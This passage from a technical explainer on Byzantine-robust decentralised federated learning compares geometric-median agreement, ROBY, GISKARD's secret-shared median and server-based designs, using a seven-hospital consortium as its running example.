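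When some peers cannot communicate directly, the network needs many independent paths between them. El Mrini and colleagues note that existing methods for fixed, sparse networks need a graph that is at least 2f-connected, meaning that removing fewer than 2f peers never splits it.

### Agreeing on a geometric median

*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, because outliers affect it less. Making only this change to MDA doesn't work. Suppose that four correct peers hold 0, four hold 1 and two are Byzantine. One Byzantine peer sends 0 only to the peers at 0, and the other sends 1 only to the peers at 1. Each peer at 0 then has five 0s and four 1s. It may keep five 0s and three 1s, whose median is 0, so it stays at 0. The peers at 1 can stay at 1 in the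 same way, so repeating these messages can keep the two groups apart forever.

In the paper's own algorithm, each peer trims the extreme values in every coordinate, which leaves a box inside the range of the correct values. The peer also computes the geometric median of every subset of n − f vectors, draws the smallest box around these medians, and moves to the middle of the overlap between the two boxes. The algorithm tolerates any f below n/3 on a synchronous network, and each round at least halves the longest side of the box around the correct peers' vectors.

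The accuracy guarantee is loose for large models. The result's distance from the true geometric median can be up to 2√d times the radius of the smallest ball containing the possible medians, a factor of about 9,700 for ResNet-50. The accuracy of over 78% reported earlier, with ten clients, is therefore better evidence for the method than this bound. The number of subsets grows quickly with n and f.

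### Privacy without a server

Removing the server does not by itself protect the patients' data, because in an all-to-all exchange every hospital can analyse the others' gradients or models. Two recent designs try to combine privacy with robustness.

In *ROBY*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) give all participants a shared dataset that they update as training proceeds. It serves as a common benchmark for applying existing robust rules, so participants can agree without a server on which models to filter out. Two layers of protection hide the individual models. Tang and colleagues report that this lowers neither accuracy nor speed, and that robustness and privacy are better than with server-based methods. The filtering depends heavily on the benchmark. If it contained no patients like hospital C's, a correct model from hospital C could look faulty to every participant.

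*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes a coordinate-wise median without revealing anyone's values. It finds the median by counting how many values lie at or below a given number. Suppose seven parties hold 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 5, 6 and 7, and the search starts with the range from −8 to 8. No values are at or below 0, so the median must be higher. Four of the seven are at or below 4, so the median is no higher than 4. Only two are at or below 2 and only three are at or below 3, so the median lies between 3 and 4, and the protocol returns 3.5.

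Each party answers every question with a 0 or a 1, which it splits into secret shares for a small committee. The committee checks that the hidden answer is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine party can change a count by at most one. Committees add up their counts and pass them up a tree, still in secret shares. The committee at the top adds random noise for differential privacy, reveals the noisy total and chooses the next question.

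Giskard tolerates fewer than n/4 Byzantine parties on a synchronous network. The busiest party's traffic grows only with a power of log n. In tests with up to a million parties, Touat and colleagues measured nearly 1,000 times less traffic for that party than with the closest competitor.

Traffic still grows in proportion to model size. If a committee has 100 members, each share takes four bytes and the search needs 11 questions, each party would have to upload at least 100 gigabytes per aggregation for ResNet-50. Giskard therefore suits very many participants with small models better than a few hospitals with a large model.

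Because Giskard relies on a median, it can also be inaccurate when the parties' data differ. Even with no Byzantine parties and no noise, a median can be a full standard deviation from the average. A rule that approximates the average could be much more accurate when few parties are Byzantine, but it would be harder to compute in secret.

| Method | What peers exchange | Peers needed | Message delays |
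|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN with MDA | Gradients and models, with everyone | 6f + 1 | Unbounded |
| LEARN with trimmed mean | Gradients and models, by reliable broadcast | 3f + 1 | Unbounded |
| MoNNA | Models, with everyone | 11f, or 5f + 1 with more rounds | Unbounded |
| Geometric median with boxes | Gradients, by reliable broadcast | 3f + 1 | Bounded |
| RPEL | Models, with a random sample | More than 8f for the proof | Bounded |
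| Giskard | Secret-shared answers, through committees | More than 4f | Bounded |

### Is it worth keeping a few servers?

Using only a few servers keeps total traffic low. With 100 workers and five servers, asynchronous ByzSGD sends 1,000 vectors in an ordinary step, compared with 9,900 for a single exchange of models among 100 peers. Sampling reduces the peers' total to 1,500 if each requests models from 15 others, and it spreads the load more evenly than servers do. Each server has to send 100 models and receive 100 gradients, which takes about 7 seconds in each direction for ResNet-50 at 10 gigabits per second, while a peer that sends and receives 15 models needs about 1 second each way.

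Having few servers also makes the system easier to attack. Five servers tolerate only one Byzantine server, so an attacker who controls two can defeat the protocol even if all 100 workers are correct. With 100 peers that use the trimmed mean, the attacker would need to control 34. If each machine independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, at least two of the five servers would be corrupt about 8% of the time, while the chance of at least 34 corrupt peers would be below one in a billion.

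This advantage depends on the protocol and on the machines. MoNNA with one exchange per step tolerates at most nine Byzantine peers out of 100, and if each peer had the same 10% risk of being corrupt, more than nine would be corrupt about 55% of the time. Dedicated servers may be much easier to secure than phones or office computers. If their risk were 1% each, two or more of the five servers would be corrupt about once in 1,000 cases. Touat and colleagues also point out that whoever runs the server in federated learning controls the training objective, the model architecture and the aggregation rule.

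Separate servers would give the seven hospitals little extra protection, because a break-in at one hospital would probably compromise both of its machines. In that case, ByzSGD would tolerate one corrupt hospital, while peers using reliable broadcast and the trimmed mean would tolerate two. But the consortium could get the same resilience with less communication by using consensus. Each hospital would send its gradient to the other six, for a total of 42 vectors, and all seven would vote on hashes to agree on the list of gradients. Every correct hospital could then compute the same new model itself instead of downloading it. The votes would add little traffic, whereas a single step of LEARN can take far more than 42 vectors.
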